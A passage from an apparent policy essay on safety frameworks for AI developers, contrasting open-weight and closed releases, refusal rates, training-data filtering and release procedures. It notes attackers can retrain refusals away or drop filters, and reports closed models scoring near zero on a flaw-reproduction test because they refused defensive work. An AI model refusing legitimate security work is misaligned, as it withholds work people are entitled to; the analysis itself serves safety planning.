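| Identity checks for risky uses | The developer can demand them | Nobody has to identify themselves |
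| Training the model to refuse | Works unless someone finds a jailbreak | Anyone can train the refusals away |
| Security against theft | Keeps the weights from attackers | Has no purpose |
| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Takes effect for everyone | Old copies keep working |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Lasts as long as the model | Lasts until someone teaches the model the missing skill |

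Mistral offers a separate safety filter that others can download, described in *Introducing Shieldstral*. A company can run a filter like this alongside an open-weight model to protect its customers, but an attacker who runs the model will leave the filter out.

Refusals have the same weakness. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. These figures are for the models as released, so they are relevant to a casual user with bad intentions but have little bearing on a group willing to retrain the model first.

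The last row of the table is the most promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which METR's template cites, found that models trained without text on biological threats still lacked that knowledge after extensive attempts to teach it to them. But they could still use such material when someone supplied it in the conversation.

Moonshot tried a similar approach to hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the amount of hacking data before it released the weights. That is the right time to act, but removing a skill is harder in cybersecurity than in biology because much of what a good programmer knows is useful for breaking into software, and Moonshot says the model rivals the top American models at coding. Moonshot announced the curbs as fears of AI-powered cyberattacks were growing, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot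 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A framework would commit Moonshot to do the same for its next model, when there may be less attention on the risk.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

Mistral argues that the safeguards on closed models hinder defenders. A security team often has to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it, and this looks like an attack to a filter. On a test in which a model reproduces a real flaw and then patches it, Mistral reports a score of 82% for the preview of Large 4. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Mistral adds that a team could lose access to a closed model in the middle of an attack. Stanciuc says some of Mistral's customers already use Large 4 to look for weaknesses in their own software.

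This is a good argument for open weights in cybersecurity, as long as defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It doesn't carry over to biological weapons. Hardly anyone needs a downloadable model that can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen, and no software update protects people from a pathogen. An open-weight developer could reasonably set a high threshold for withholding a model's weights because of its hacking skill, and a much lower threshold for biology.

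If one open-weight developer held back a model, a rival might release a similar one a few months later, as the collective action argument predicts. But very few companies are close to the best open-weight models, so a delay by the leader still gives everyone a few more months before a model that capable is openly available.

### What an open-weight developer has to decide beforehand

An open-weight developer has to get almost everything right before the weights go online, whereas a closed developer can release a model carefully, watch what happens and add safeguards later. Most of an open-weight developer's framework should therefore be about the decision to release the weights.

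Mistral took several precautions when it released Large 4. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview available only through its own moderated service. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the same model with fewer restrictions. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

The procedure had two weaknesses that a framework could have prevented. Mistral announced on the first day that it would release the weights by the end of the month, so acting on a bad test result would have been embarrassing. It also kept training the model for three weeks during the tests, so some testers may never have seen the released version. A framework could have listed the results that would stop the release and required the last round of tests to use the final weights.

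The tests also have to cover what an attacker could turn the model into. Before release, the developer should take a copy of the model, remove its refusals, train it further in the dangerous subject, connect it to suitable tools and test it against the threshold. The developer should also leave a margin below the threshold, because people will go on improving the released model for years, and a model that falls just short at release may be well past the threshold within months.

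A developer must also decide how much weight to give to models that are already available. Releasing a model adds little risk if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, the increases add up. The framework should therefore name the model used for comparison and require evidence that the new one is no more dangerous, even after modification.

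### What a first framework should contain

The best starting point depends on the company.

| | Frontier developer with closed models | Open-weight developer near the frontier | Small company approaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control and manipulation | The same, including what others could add after release | Those that its models could plausibly pose |
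| Thresholds | Its own, with at least one level that no model of its has reached | A level in each area above which the weights stay private | Scores of models that other developers have treated as dangerous |
| Tests | During training, before internal use and before release | On the final weights and on a copy modified as an attacker would modify it | Public tests before each major release |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and security, ready before release | Filtered training data, and a moderated preview before the weights | No release above the threshold until outside experts have checked the protections |
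| Who decides | A named executive, whom the board can overrule | A named executive who can cancel an announced release | The chief executive, with advice from a named outsider |
| What it publishes | Results and reasons for each release, and reports on models used internally | Test results before the weights | A page or two, including what it has not tested |

A frontier developer has the most material to copy. If it combined its peers' best practices, it would earn just over half the possible marks in the SaferAI study, and the easiest of those practices to adopt concern who is in charge. It also needs rules for models it never releases, since its most capable model may be one of them. METR's template, as revised in November 2025, includes a section on reports about internal use.

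Developers should be careful about copying the template's numbers. Its tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time on exercises that take a typical expert eight hours. Its tier for automated research begins at machine-learning projects of the same length, or when AI more than doubles researchers' speed. METR wrote these in August 2025 as examples and warned that the listed safeguards might not be sufficient. A frontier developer that adopted them now could already be past the highest tier. The template's rule that every danger must have at least one tier the company has not yet reached will stay useful longer, as will its advice to estimate when models will reach the next tier.

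A small company can start by committing to do more at a stated point. Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, named four dangers in its framework and roughly described the ability that would make each one serious. It committed to developing detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model. Such a commitment requires little work while the company is far from the frontier, and outsiders can check it when the company announces a frontier model.

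Most AI companies should not adopt a framework. A company that builds a product on someone else's closed model can rely on that developer's safeguards, and needs ordinary policies on privacy, fraud and security. The same goes for makers of small specialist models, such as one that transcribes medical notes, and for most university groups. A framework would suggest that their models pose dangers they don't, and would make it harder to tell which companies are promising something important. If one of them later trains a much larger model, or gives an open-weight model extra training in biology or hacking, it should run the public tests before releasing the result.
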